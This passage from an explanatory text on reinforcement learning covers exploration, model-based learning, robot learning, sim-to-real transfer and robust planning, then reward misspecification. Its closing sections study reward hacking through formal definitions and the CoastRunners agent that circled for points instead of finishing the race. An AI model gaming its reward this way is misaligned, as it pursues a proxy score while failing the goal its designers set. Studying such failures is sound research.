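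If an action looks best only because of its bonus, trying it shrinks the bonus and improves the estimate. If the action really is the best, the robot loses nothing by taking it. The bonuses also pass backwards through the Bellman equation, so the robot will cross ten familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one. In the building with 20 junctions, an optimistic robot makes each wrong turn at most once, so it gets through by the 21st attempt.

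In the corridor example, suppose the bonus after $n$ trips is $110/\sqrt{n}$, where 110 is the difference in reward between a safe delivery and a fall. If the robot falls on its first trip, the short corridor's inflated value is −100 + 110 = 10. That is still above 7, so the robot tries the short corridor again.

However, this can lead to many falls when the short corridor really is bad. With a fall probability of 5%, its true value is 4.5, but the bonus makes it look better than the long one for about 1,900 trips, with about 97 falls. Zhang and colleagues use a bonus that depends on how much the outcomes vary. With all the constants in that bonus set to 1, the trials would end after about 170 trips and 8 or 9 falls. In a regret bound, falls count only as lost reward.

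### Does learning a model save experience?

Murphy's claim that model-based learning needs fewer real interactions depends on several premises, some of which are more secure than others.

One reason model-based methods can need less data than model-free ones is that the next state contains information that the reward doesn't. In some problems this matters a lot. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) reports a proof for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard problem in control engineering. For one family of these systems, two common model-free approaches need more data than estimating a model and planning with it, by at least a factor of the number of state variables. The proof covers only those two approaches, so it doesn't rule out a better model-free method.

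Planning can also make fuller use of old data, though much of this advantage disappears if a model-free learner stores its transitions and trains on them many times. Without that reuse, Q-learning changes one table entry after each step, while a planner can update values throughout the table after a single fall.

For small state spaces, model-based and model-free methods reach the same final rate. Agarwal and colleagues proved that counting and planning is minimax optimal for a range of errors, but a model-free method called variance-reduced Q-value iteration had already reached the optimal rate in 2018. Model-based methods have better guarantees when data are scarce. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that two model-based methods achieve the optimal rate as soon as the number of samples exceeds about $SA/(1-\gamma)$,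 which is a million transitions in the example above. The guarantee for variance-reduced Q-value iteration starts at about $10^{10}$ transitions.

The gap between model-based and model-free methods is much larger online. Zhang and colleagues' model-based algorithm has an optimal guarantee from the first episode, while the best model-free guarantee they cite becomes optimal only after about $SAH^9$ episodes, or $10^{22}$ in the example.

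These gaps are in what has been proved and may not reflect real differences between the methods. Model-based learning used to have worse guarantees in some respects, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that the earlier analysis was the cause, not the method. The same could be true of model-free learning. It also needs less memory: in the online example, it stores about a million numbers, while a model may need a billion.

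The weakest premise is that the model is easier to learn than a good policy. This certainly holds for chess, whose rules are far simpler than a strategy for playing well. But in a large building where keeping left always leads to the goal, the policy is far simpler than the floor plan. When the states are camera images, a model may have to predict shadows and passers-by that don't affect the reward.

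Images also make the rates above useless, because $S$ becomes extremely large and the robot may never see the same state twice. It has to generalise from similar states using function approximation, usually with a neural network. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Li (2025), studies a learner that looks for the best policy in a given class, without assuming that the class contains the best possible policy. Even with a simulator, the number of samples the learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

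To see why, suppose wrong turns no longer end the attempt. Each of the 20 turns leads to a new junction, and the customer is in one of the million rooms at the end. If nothing along the way hints at the right room, neither a learned model nor a bonus can help, and the learner has to try half a million rooms on average. Li also proves that exploring can be harder than using a simulator in this setting. A learner with a simulator can search some policy classes efficiently, but has no guarantee of doing so online.

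### What makes real problems easier

Worst-case problems are unusually unpredictable and have no pattern that a learner could use. Real ones are often easier in several ways.

Many systems are nearly deterministic. Zhang and colleagues show that in such systems, the total regret of their algorithm stops growing at about $SAH^2$. In the example, the average shortfall then drops to 1 after about $10^8$ episodes instead of $10^{10}$. The best actions in similar states also tend to be similar, so a network can apply what it learns in one state to many others.

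Designers can shorten the horizon as well. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning only to the hardest part of each robot task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. The robots receive 50 commands a second, so this part takes 250 to 1,000 commands. The policy chooses ten commands at a time, which reduces the number of decisions to between 25 and 100. On a task that involved plugging in an Ethernet cable, two methods that choose one command at a time failed to learn with the same amount of data.

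The learner can also start from a policy that is already fairly good and explore only behaviour close to it, but building that first policy requires data too.

### Atari games

Atari video games became the standard test after Mnih and colleagues published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in 2015. Their program, DQN, combined Q-learning with a neural network that took screen images as input. It reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of 49 games, but needed about 38 days of play for each game.

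The Atari 100k benchmark covers 26 games and allows only 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play per game. That is about 1/500 of the experience used to train DQN. Scores are usually scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is average human play.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a strong model-free program. It uses a much larger network than DQN, resets part of it at intervals and trains heavily on stored transitions. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF gets its best results with eight updates per step, 32 times as many. BBF also learns to predict its own internal description of future states, so the distinction between model-free and model-based learning isn't sharp here.

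Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, compared three versions of BBF, with five runs per game and two updates per step. They averaged the middle half of the scores so a few very easy games wouldn't dominate. Ordinary BBF scored 0.84. An ensemble of five BBF networks scored 0.96 but took eight times as much computing. A single network slightly larger than the whole ensemble scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much. The ensemble's gain was modest, and the ensemble beat ordinary BBF on only 15 of the 26 games.

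The best-known model-based programs for these games are the Dreamer series by Hafner and colleagues. Dreamer compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward. It then trains its policy on predicted sequences instead of real play. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean score of 1.25 for DreamerV3, compared with 0.54 to 0.93 for four programs that don't plan with a learned model.

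This only weakly supports model-based learning. The DreamerV3 scores come from its own paper, not from a new run under the same conditions. Its lead also varies by game. It scored 20,300 points on BattleZone, where the other four averaged between about 4,900 and 12,400, but it did worse than all of them on Breakout. The table leaves out BBF, and Feigenbaum and colleagues use a different kind of average, so the two sets of results don't show which approach is better.

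Learned models can also be shared between games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of the human score with one model for all the games. STORM, an earlier model-based program, scored 114.2% when the same researchers reran it.

The limit of 100,000 decisions covers only the final training run. It excludes the play used to choose BBF's published settings, which Feigenbaum and colleagues reused.

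### Learning on real robots

On a physical robot, every attempt takes time and wears out parts. *WorldSample* (2026) notes that learning complex manipulation from scratch takes a very large number of attempts. Several recent systems therefore start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on demonstrations, then trained a small second network to correct the VLA's movements in response to the latest camera image. They tested the combination on four fast tasks, such as balancing a ball and picking up a block from a rotating plate. With at most 10 minutes of robot data per task, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97%, over 30 trials per task.

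The 10 minutes don't include the VLA's original training or the demonstrations. People also had to reset some of the tasks and write a rule to detect success in each one. A comparison method that had demonstrations but no VLA averaged only 15%. Reinforcement learning was responsible for only part of the gain, since training the VLA to allow for its own delay reached 60% without any reinforcement learning.

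Xu and colleagues used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task, after 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. On a difficult screw-driving task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The robot data again exclude resets and other overhead, which can take up most of the session. On the Ethernet task, for example, collecting 5 minutes of data from the difficult part took about 40 minutes.

Better exploration also helps on real robots. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) varies the written instruction given to a VLA so the robot tries different but sensible behaviours. After 128 attempts per task, the method's average success rate was more than twice that of a version that added random noise to the movements.

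Short training times are much less impressive if every attempt starts in nearly the same position. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nut-and-peg task. A standard method succeeded 84% of the time when the peg was fixed and the nut always started in a narrow strip, but it never succeeded when both could start almost anywhere on a table. The success rate of HIL-SERL, a well-known system in which a person steps in to correct the robot, fell from 94% to 2%.

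Ankile and colleagues also collected the training budgets that earlier systems had reported:

| System and task | Demonstrations | Time on the robot | Variation in the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, inserting a circuit board | 20 | 20 minutes | arm within 10 × 10 cm |
| ConRFT, inserting a wheel | 30, plus corrections | 1 hour | object within 2 cm |
| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | 20, plus corrections | 1.25 hours | object within 4 cm and 10° |
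| RL-100, folding a box | 200 | 15.3 hours | object within 75 × 55 cm |
| Ankile and colleagues, inserting a marker | 100, plus corrections | 1.5 hours, plus 6.1 hours of tests | marker within 15 × 30 cm, at any angle |

The rows aren't fully comparable. For example, SERL's policy can handle a change in the arm's starting position more easily than a change in the object's position, because it uses positions measured relative to where the arm starts. The last row counts only recorded movement. In the one session that Ankile and colleagues timed, recording 104 minutes of movement took 5.2 hours.

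One method starts more attempts from positions where the robot has failed. Combined with a learned value estimate for choosing between possible movements, it raised the final success rate by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that only imitates human corrections.

Two other results show how much the starting conditions matter. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) varied the starting positions widely and reached an average success rate of 75% after 160 minutes of training, compared with 40% for HIL-SERL. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports faster learning than SERL from a single demonstration, but did not vary the starting conditions.

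The robot budgets also leave out much of the design work. Ankile and colleagues, for example, compared several versions of their value estimate in earlier simulated experiments, one of which ran for 15 rounds of data collection. Those experiments took no robot time, so they don't appear in the table. A team without a good simulator would have to make such comparisons on the robot.

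## Training in a simulator and acting in the real world

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and it can practise much faster than a real one. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to control a humanoid robot's walking from years of experience, simulated in a few hours. But a simulator is a transition model, and a policy trained in it can exploit the model's errors.

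Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated system and the real one. The performance gap is the difference that this makes to a particular policy $\pi$:

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|,$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return. For the simulator that put the fall probability at 1% instead of 5%, the performance gap is 8.9 − 4.5 = 4.4 for a policy that uses the short corridor and zero for one that uses the long corridor. Designers can therefore shrink the performance gap without improving the simulator. A small gap isn't enough, though, since a robot that never leaves the loading bay earns nothing in either world.

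Simulators differ from reality in several ways:

- **Contact.** Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify how they touch. Real materials bend, stick and slip.
- **Sensing.** Simulators often add the same simple random noise to every reading. A real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects.
- **Delay.** Real commands and measurements take time to arrive. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm during a delay of 0.1 seconds.
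- **Actuators.** Simulated motors usually produce the requested force at once. Real motors lag, gears have play, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors just when the robot accelerates hardest.
- **Other agents.** Simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns. If they always step aside, a policy may learn to drive straight at them.

These differences can also limit what a policy learns during training. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies grasping with a robot hand, reports that simulated training often fails to teach policies to use touch well.

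### Fitting the simulator to real data

The most direct response is system identification, which means adjusting the simulator to match recordings from the real robot. Engineers replay the robot's recorded actions in the simulator, measure the distance between the simulated and real states, and change settings such as friction, mass and delay to reduce that distance.

The recordings have to be varied enough to separate one cause from another. Suppose a robot brakes from 2 m/s and stops after 60 cm. One simulator reproduces this with weak brakes and no delay. Another has stronger brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds, so the robot rolls 20 cm and then brakes for 40 cm. Both match the recording. But from 3 m/s, the first predicts a stopping distance of 135 cm and the second 120 cm, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A recording at a second speed would show which one is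 right.

If no settings make the simulator fit the recordings, its form is probably wrong. Engineers can then train a residual model, which learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real outcomes and adds it to the predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models for soft robot arms and for the air forces on fast drones. The learned correction is reliable only near the recorded states, and any fit can become outdated as the real system drifts.

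### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of the simulator. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain setting, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for each version. If $\xi$ stands for the settings and $\mu$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big].$$

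Suppose the fall probability $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 4%, with every value equally likely. The short corridor is then worth 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8 on average, so the policy picks it over the long corridor, which is worth 7. This choice is wrong when $p$ is above 2.7%, about a third of the range.

Randomisation adds no caution here. The short corridor's value is linear in $p$, so a range of 0 to 4% leads to the same decision as a known probability of 2%. The method helps more when a single behaviour works fairly well across the whole range. A walking robot trained on many kinds of floor might learn a wider stance, which slows it slightly on a dry floor but keeps it upright on a wet one.

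The ranges are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real robot's values. If they are too wide, the policy must handle conditions that never occur and may not learn at all. One solution is to start with narrow ranges and widen them automatically as the policy improves.

### Policies that infer the current dynamics

A policy that can't tell which environment it is in has to compromise, and *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that more data can't remove the resulting loss. Suppose the best action in some state differs between two environments, and the wrong action loses at least $\delta$ in each. A policy that takes the first environment's best action with probability $q$ loses at least $\delta(1-q)$ in that environment and $\delta q$ in the other, and one of these is always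 at least $\delta/2$. In the corridor example, the wrong choice loses 3 if $p$ is 0 and 1.4 if $p$ is 4%, so any such policy loses at least 0.7 per delivery in one of the two cases.

The alternative is to infer the dynamics while acting. Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method for legged robots, does this in three steps:

1. In the simulator, one network receives the true friction, weight and other settings and compresses them into a short code. The policy takes this code as an extra input.
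2. A second network learns to estimate the code from the robot's recent movements and commands.
3. On the real robot, where the true settings are unknown, the second network supplies the code and keeps updating it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that shows how much a policy can gain from inference. The program has to choose between two doors, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. It isn't told which is which, and it returns to the doors every two steps. The best fixed policy picks a door at random each time, while a policy with a memory only has to guess once, because the first result reveals which door leads to the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed policy is worth 2.4 and the policy with a memory 4.3.

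Inference is much harder in the corridor, because the most direct evidence about $p$ is a fall. It works well only if there is safer evidence, such as wheel slip in the lobby. Han and Feng therefore also make the policy risk-averse while its estimate of the environment is poor, and less so as the estimate improves.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set, which contains every model that the designer considers possible. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the robust version of the Bellman equation:

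$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The only change from the ordinary equation is the "min", which selects the worst distribution in that set. Value iteration still works, and each sweep still multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

With $p$ between 0 and 4%, the worst-case return for the short corridor is 10 − 110 × 0.04 = 5.6. The robust planner therefore takes the long corridor, which returns 7, while a policy trained with domain randomisation takes the short one, which returns 7.8 on average.

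The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case for each state and action doesn't depend on the worst case for any other. It is called this because any allowed width of a rectangle can go with any allowed height. A weaker version lets actions in the same state share an unknown, but doesn't let different states share one.

The assumption can make a planner too pessimistic. Suppose a route worth 10 passes through a lobby and a canteen, and a crowd in either place lowers that value by 3. There is only one crowd, so the route is worth 7. A rectangular set allows a crowd in both places at once, so the planner values the route at 4. If another route is worth 6, the planner takes it and earns 1 less on every trip.

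Grand-Clément proves that without the assumption, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

Robust planning can also undervalue learning. Grand-Clément proves that if the uncertainty set is rectangular and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its models, some fixed policy does as well in the worst case as any policy with memory. In the two-door example, a convex set must include a world where each door gives a reward half the time. Nothing the program observes in that world can help it choose a door, so memory no longer improves its worst case.

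### Is robustness too cautious?

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much reward. In the corridor example, the long route yields 0.8 less reward per delivery than the short one on average if all values of $p$ are equally likely, and 3 less if $p$ is zero. The short route yields at most 1.4 less than the long one. A designer who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose the short route.

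That calculation is misleading if the penalty of 100 leaves out possible harm to the person at the bottom of the stairs. At a fall probability of 4%, a thousand deliveries through the short corridor would result in about 40 falls.

The decision also depends entirely on the top of the range. If the designer could lower it from 4% to 2.5%, the worst case for the short corridor would be 7.25, and the robust planner would choose that corridor. Ruling out values above 2.7% with 95% confidence would take about 110 trips in a row without a fall. Much of the caution therefore comes from a lack of data and should fade as data accumulate.

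The opposite objection is that the real system may lie outside the set, since robustness protects only against the errors that the designer thought to include. If $p$ is 6%, the short corridor is worth 3.4, below its supposed worst case of 5.6. The robust planner happens to avoid this error because it chose the long route. But it also assumed that nobody falls there. If a new ramp in the long corridor causes falls on 2% of trips, that route is worth 4.9 instead of 7, but the planner will keep using it.

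### Results on real robots

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy in a randomised simulation to turn a block in a robot hand. In 10 trials on the real hand, the policy achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 50, the maximum, in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero on the real hand. A 2019 follow-up widened the randomisation ranges automatically, and the hand carried out the full solution of a maximally scrambled Rubik's cube in 2 of 10 trials.

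Kaufmann and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Their policy, Swift, learned in a simulator that they had corrected with data from real flights. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its 10 losses, 8 involved a collision with a gate or the other drone.

Figure reports that a single walking policy ran on 10 of its humanoid robots without any adjustment. The company used domain randomisation and a fast controller on each robot that measures the force at the joints and corrects motor errors. This is good evidence that the policy can handle small differences between robots, but Figure's post doesn't give the number of trials or falls.

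The tests of SPiDR by As and colleagues, described below, used 10 trials per policy on a four-legged robot. Trials on this scale can show that a policy works, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. A robot that falls in one trial out of four still has about a 6% chance of completing 10 trials without a fall.

### Task success and safety

A policy trained in a simulator can still perform its task well in the real world but no longer be safe. Suppose two policies for delivery robots both succeed 96% of the time. The first fails by delivering late, while the second fails by falling down the stairs, which breaks a robot about once every 25 deliveries.

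Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, argue that task success and general robustness count as evidence of safety only if they are tied to a specific hazard. Swift's wins, for example, show that its racing skill transferred, but its collisions would matter much more if it flew near people. The paper also separates evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results.

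A separate mechanism can handle some of the safety. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), a manipulation policy moves from simulation to a real robot, where a mechanism checks the camera calibration and blocks any action outside set limits. However, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that such mechanisms can widen the reality gap. If a real robot stops at a virtual wall that was missing from the simulator, the policy has never learned what to do next. Engineers can reduce this problem by putting the same limits in the simulator.

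### Penalising disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds caution only to the safety constraint. The policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected safety cost, such as the discounted number of collisions, below a limit $d$. The paper proves a bound, related to the simulation lemma, showing that the real safety cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real next states. A policy can therefore meet the limit in simulation but exceed it in reality.

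Nobody can measure that distance without real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute:

1. Draw many versions of the simulator, as in domain randomisation, and run the policy in them.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to several other versions and compare the next states they predict.
3. Add up the variances of these predictions across all the state variables to get $v(s,a)$.
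4. Replace the safety cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy with any standard method for constrained problems.

Suppose the constraint allows falls on at most 2.5% of deliveries, and the simulators' fall rates for the short corridor range from 0 to 4%, with an average of 2%. Domain randomisation accepts the short corridor because the average is within the limit, even though the real rate may be 4%. Adding a penalty of more than half a percentage point for disagreement between the simulators would rule it out.

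As and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1 (ten trials per policy). On both, the policies trained with domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it in reality. SPiDR's policies met the limit in both settings. On the Go1, the two methods' policies lost similar amounts of reward when moved to the real robot, so reward alone would not have revealed the safety problem. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because its slower policies didn't overshoot the target.

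In Go1 trials by As and colleagues, SPiDR completed all of its trials, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed commands successfully in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference.

SPiDR's safety proof assumes that the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality, but the designer has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing that gap. The simulators can also share a mistake, as an ensemble of learned models can. If they all leave out water on the floor, for example, the penalty will be too small. In one simulated car task, SPiDR met the limit even though the training simulator left out effects present in the test. This may be because those effects mattered most in fast driving, which the penalty already discouraged.

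Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that such a guarantee covers the training procedure rather than the particular policy in its real environment. They propose a test that uses real data instead.

### Certifying the gap

Another approach is to measure the gap and prove a bound on it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that includes randomness. The bound can vary with the state and action, so a controller needs to be careful only where the model is inaccurate.

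They sample states across the whole range and run the simulator many times for each sampled state and action. They then compare the average outcome with the model's prediction and fit the smallest function that is at least as large as every difference. They add one margin for the limited number of runs and another for the states between the samples. The controller treats the resulting bound as a disturbance it must withstand.

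Suppose the robot's next position has a standard deviation of at most 10 cm. With 400 runs for a given state and action, the chance that the average position is off by more than 5 cm is at most 1%. Doing this for 1,000 states and 10 actions takes 4 million runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on most real robots.

Ignoring randomness can be dangerous. When Sangeerth and colleagues tested an earlier controller that assumed a simulator without randomness, a small wheeled robot collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. Their own certificate accounts for randomness, but it bounds the distance to the simulator rather than to the real world, so it is useful for a real robot only if the simulator is accurate.

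### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

A policy could also stop when it reaches a situation its training did not prepare it for. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this for imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert. Its method, SeqRejectron, needs full demonstrations from the training environment, but from the new one it needs only the states the expert visits, not the expert's actions.

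The method finds all the candidate policies that match the demonstrations. It chooses one to run and uses the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of others as validators. The robot follows the chosen policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops. For example, if every demonstration took place on a dry floor, the candidates may disagree about what the expert would do on a visibly wet one.

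Goel and colleagues require a policy to be complete, meaning that it rarely stops in the training environment, and sound, meaning that it does almost as well as the expert in the new environment until it stops. Both requirements are necessary because a policy could be perfectly sound by always stopping or perfectly complete by never stopping.

The method can provably meet both requirements however much the dynamics have changed. The amount of data needed doesn't grow directly with the length of the task, but the constants are large. With a million candidate policies, the simplest bound requires about 2 million recordings of each kind to keep both the stopping rate and the relative loss below 10% with 95% confidence, though real problems may need far fewer.

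The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops. This is fine for a delivery robot at the fork, but not for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway. Since the guarantee compares the robot's performance with the expert's, the robot can still fall wherever the expert would.

### Learned world models as simulators

Developers increasingly use learned models, often called world models, in place of hand-written simulators. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which its equations hold, while a learned one depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. Realistic images can also hide physical mistakes. A video of a robot crossing a wet floor may look perfect even if the robot should have slipped.

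World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation and then varies the objects, physics and camera position. The company claims that manipulation policies trained entirely in these simulations work directly on several kinds of real robot. It also claims that simulated tests predict which policies will do better in reality.

Predicting which policy is better is easier than predicting how safe it is. Suppose three policies succeed 95%, 90% and 80% of the time in simulation, but 70%, 60% and 40% of the time on the robot. The two sets of results are perfectly correlated, so the simulator ranks the policies correctly. But it predicts a 5% failure rate for the best policy, when the real rate is 30%.

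Wang and colleagues add that a model used to evaluate policies has to be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. If a world model wrongly predicts that robots don't slip on wet floors, a policy trained in it may learn to drive across wet floors at full speed. The same model would then give that policy a high safety score.

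## When the reward leaves out part of the goal

A robot with a perfect transition model can still take the wrong corridor if its reward model is wrong. Reward models can be wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse but need different fixes.

A sparse reward, such as one that comes only at the end of a 20-turn delivery, is correct, so the only difficulty is finding the policy that maximises it. A noisy reward is correct on average. If a faulty sensor adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each delivery's score, the average over 100 deliveries is typically off by only about 0.5.

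More data won't correct a proxy reward that omits part of the goal. If a delivery robot's score counts deliveries but not scraped walls, a million deliveries won't teach the robot to avoid the walls. A learned reward model may be accurate for the outcomes raters compared but wrong for others. More ratings fix this only if they cover the outcomes the new policy produces.

### When an omission changes the decision

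With a fall probability of 1%, the short corridor is worth 8.9 per delivery and the long one 7, a lead of 1.9. Suppose the robot also disturbs people who work along the short corridor, and the reward leaves this out. If the disturbance lowers the short corridor's true value by 1.5 per delivery, to 7.4, it is still the better choice. If the disturbance lowers it by 4, to 4.9, the robot loses 2.1 on every delivery by taking the short corridor instead of the long one.

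The omission matters only if the short corridor's hidden harm exceeds the long one's by more than 1.9. A disturbance worth 4 in both corridors would cancel out.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a similar example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the reward leaves out the kitchen, a higher score never means a worse result. If it leaves out the bedroom too, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

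Rounding can have the same effect. A reward of 1 for every room is harmless if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If they are 1, 1.5 and 3, the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together but scores half as much.

### An exact definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Formally, the set of allowed policies must contain two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

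$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. When the reward omits a harm of 4, the two corridors fit this definition: the short one has the higher proxy value (8.9 against 7) and the lower true value (4.9 against 7).

They prove that nearly every proxy is hackable if a policy may give any probability to each action. The exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards values all policies equally. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward leaves out only the kitchen. This is harmless only if the robot can't randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 and has a true value of 1.9. A robot that cleans just the attic scores higher, at 1, but its true value is only 1.

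As with the theorem about exploitable transition models, any reversal is enough, however small and even if training would never reach it. A policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but no one expects a dishwasher to learn that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people worry about. The definition assumes a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference route has a true reward of 7, the best route 9, and the route with the highest proxy score 8. The proxy is hackable in the first sense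 because it ranks the route worth 8 above the route worth 9. But the route it ranks highest is still better than the reference route, so choosing it isn't reward hacking under this definition.

### What choices and ratings reveal about a reward

Learning the reward from people's behaviour or preferences can avoid some omissions, but neither fully determines the reward. The porter's habit of taking the long corridor is ambiguous even if everyone knows that the probability of a fall is 1%. If a delivery is worth 7 by that route and 10 by the shorter one, the habit shows only that the porter assigns a fall a penalty above 290, so a penalty of 300 would explain the choice as well as one of 3,000.

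Preference data have similar gaps. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers outcome $i$ to outcome $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(R_i-R_j)/\beta\big)}.$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards and $\beta$ is the noise in the ratings. With $\beta = 3$, a rater prefers a delivery worth 10 to one worth 7 about 73% of the time. Adding 50 to both rewards leaves this figure unchanged, and so does doubling both the rewards and the noise. A designer therefore can't learn the scale of the reward from ratings, which is a problem when combining the learned reward with something measured in other units, such as the cost of electricity.

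Ratings also provide little information about extreme outcomes. If a fall is worth −100, the chance that a rater prefers it to a slow delivery is about $e^{-36}$. If it is worth −300, the chance is about $e^{-102}$. No realistic dataset would contain even one such rating, so the two penalties can't be told apart from the data. But with a fall probability of 2%, the short corridor is better under the first penalty and the long one is better under the second.

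There are also outcomes that nobody has compared. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent, so the best estimate for an unrated response is the average reward. A neural network would still give that response a specific score, but one that depends on how the network generalises, which the ratings haven't tested.

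### Rewards for states that can't occur

A flawed transition model makes this worse because it can predict states that don't exist. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) returns to Shooter, the game with three moving targets. The reward is −1 for each shot, 20 for a bullseye and 10 for any other hit. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small area around it. That area sometimes doesn't include the bullet, so the predicted image of a hit is garbled.

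The planner then needs a reward for the garbled picture. Real game images can't supply one, because the picture never appears in the game. Even a reward function that is right about every real picture doesn't help, since it could assign any number to an impossible one. The most useful reward for planning is probably 20, because that is what the real game would have given, but this value is right only for this particular model's mistakes.

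Talvitie concludes that when the transition model is misspecified, developers can't train the transition and reward models separately. Talvitie's method accounts for the rewards predicted in states that the transition model generates. In experiments, the method greatly improved planning with a flawed transition model, while a reward model trained in the usual way, or even a perfect reward function, could lead to catastrophic plans.

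### From the boat race to abrupt failures

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of reward hacking. In the game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a boat race, but they score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

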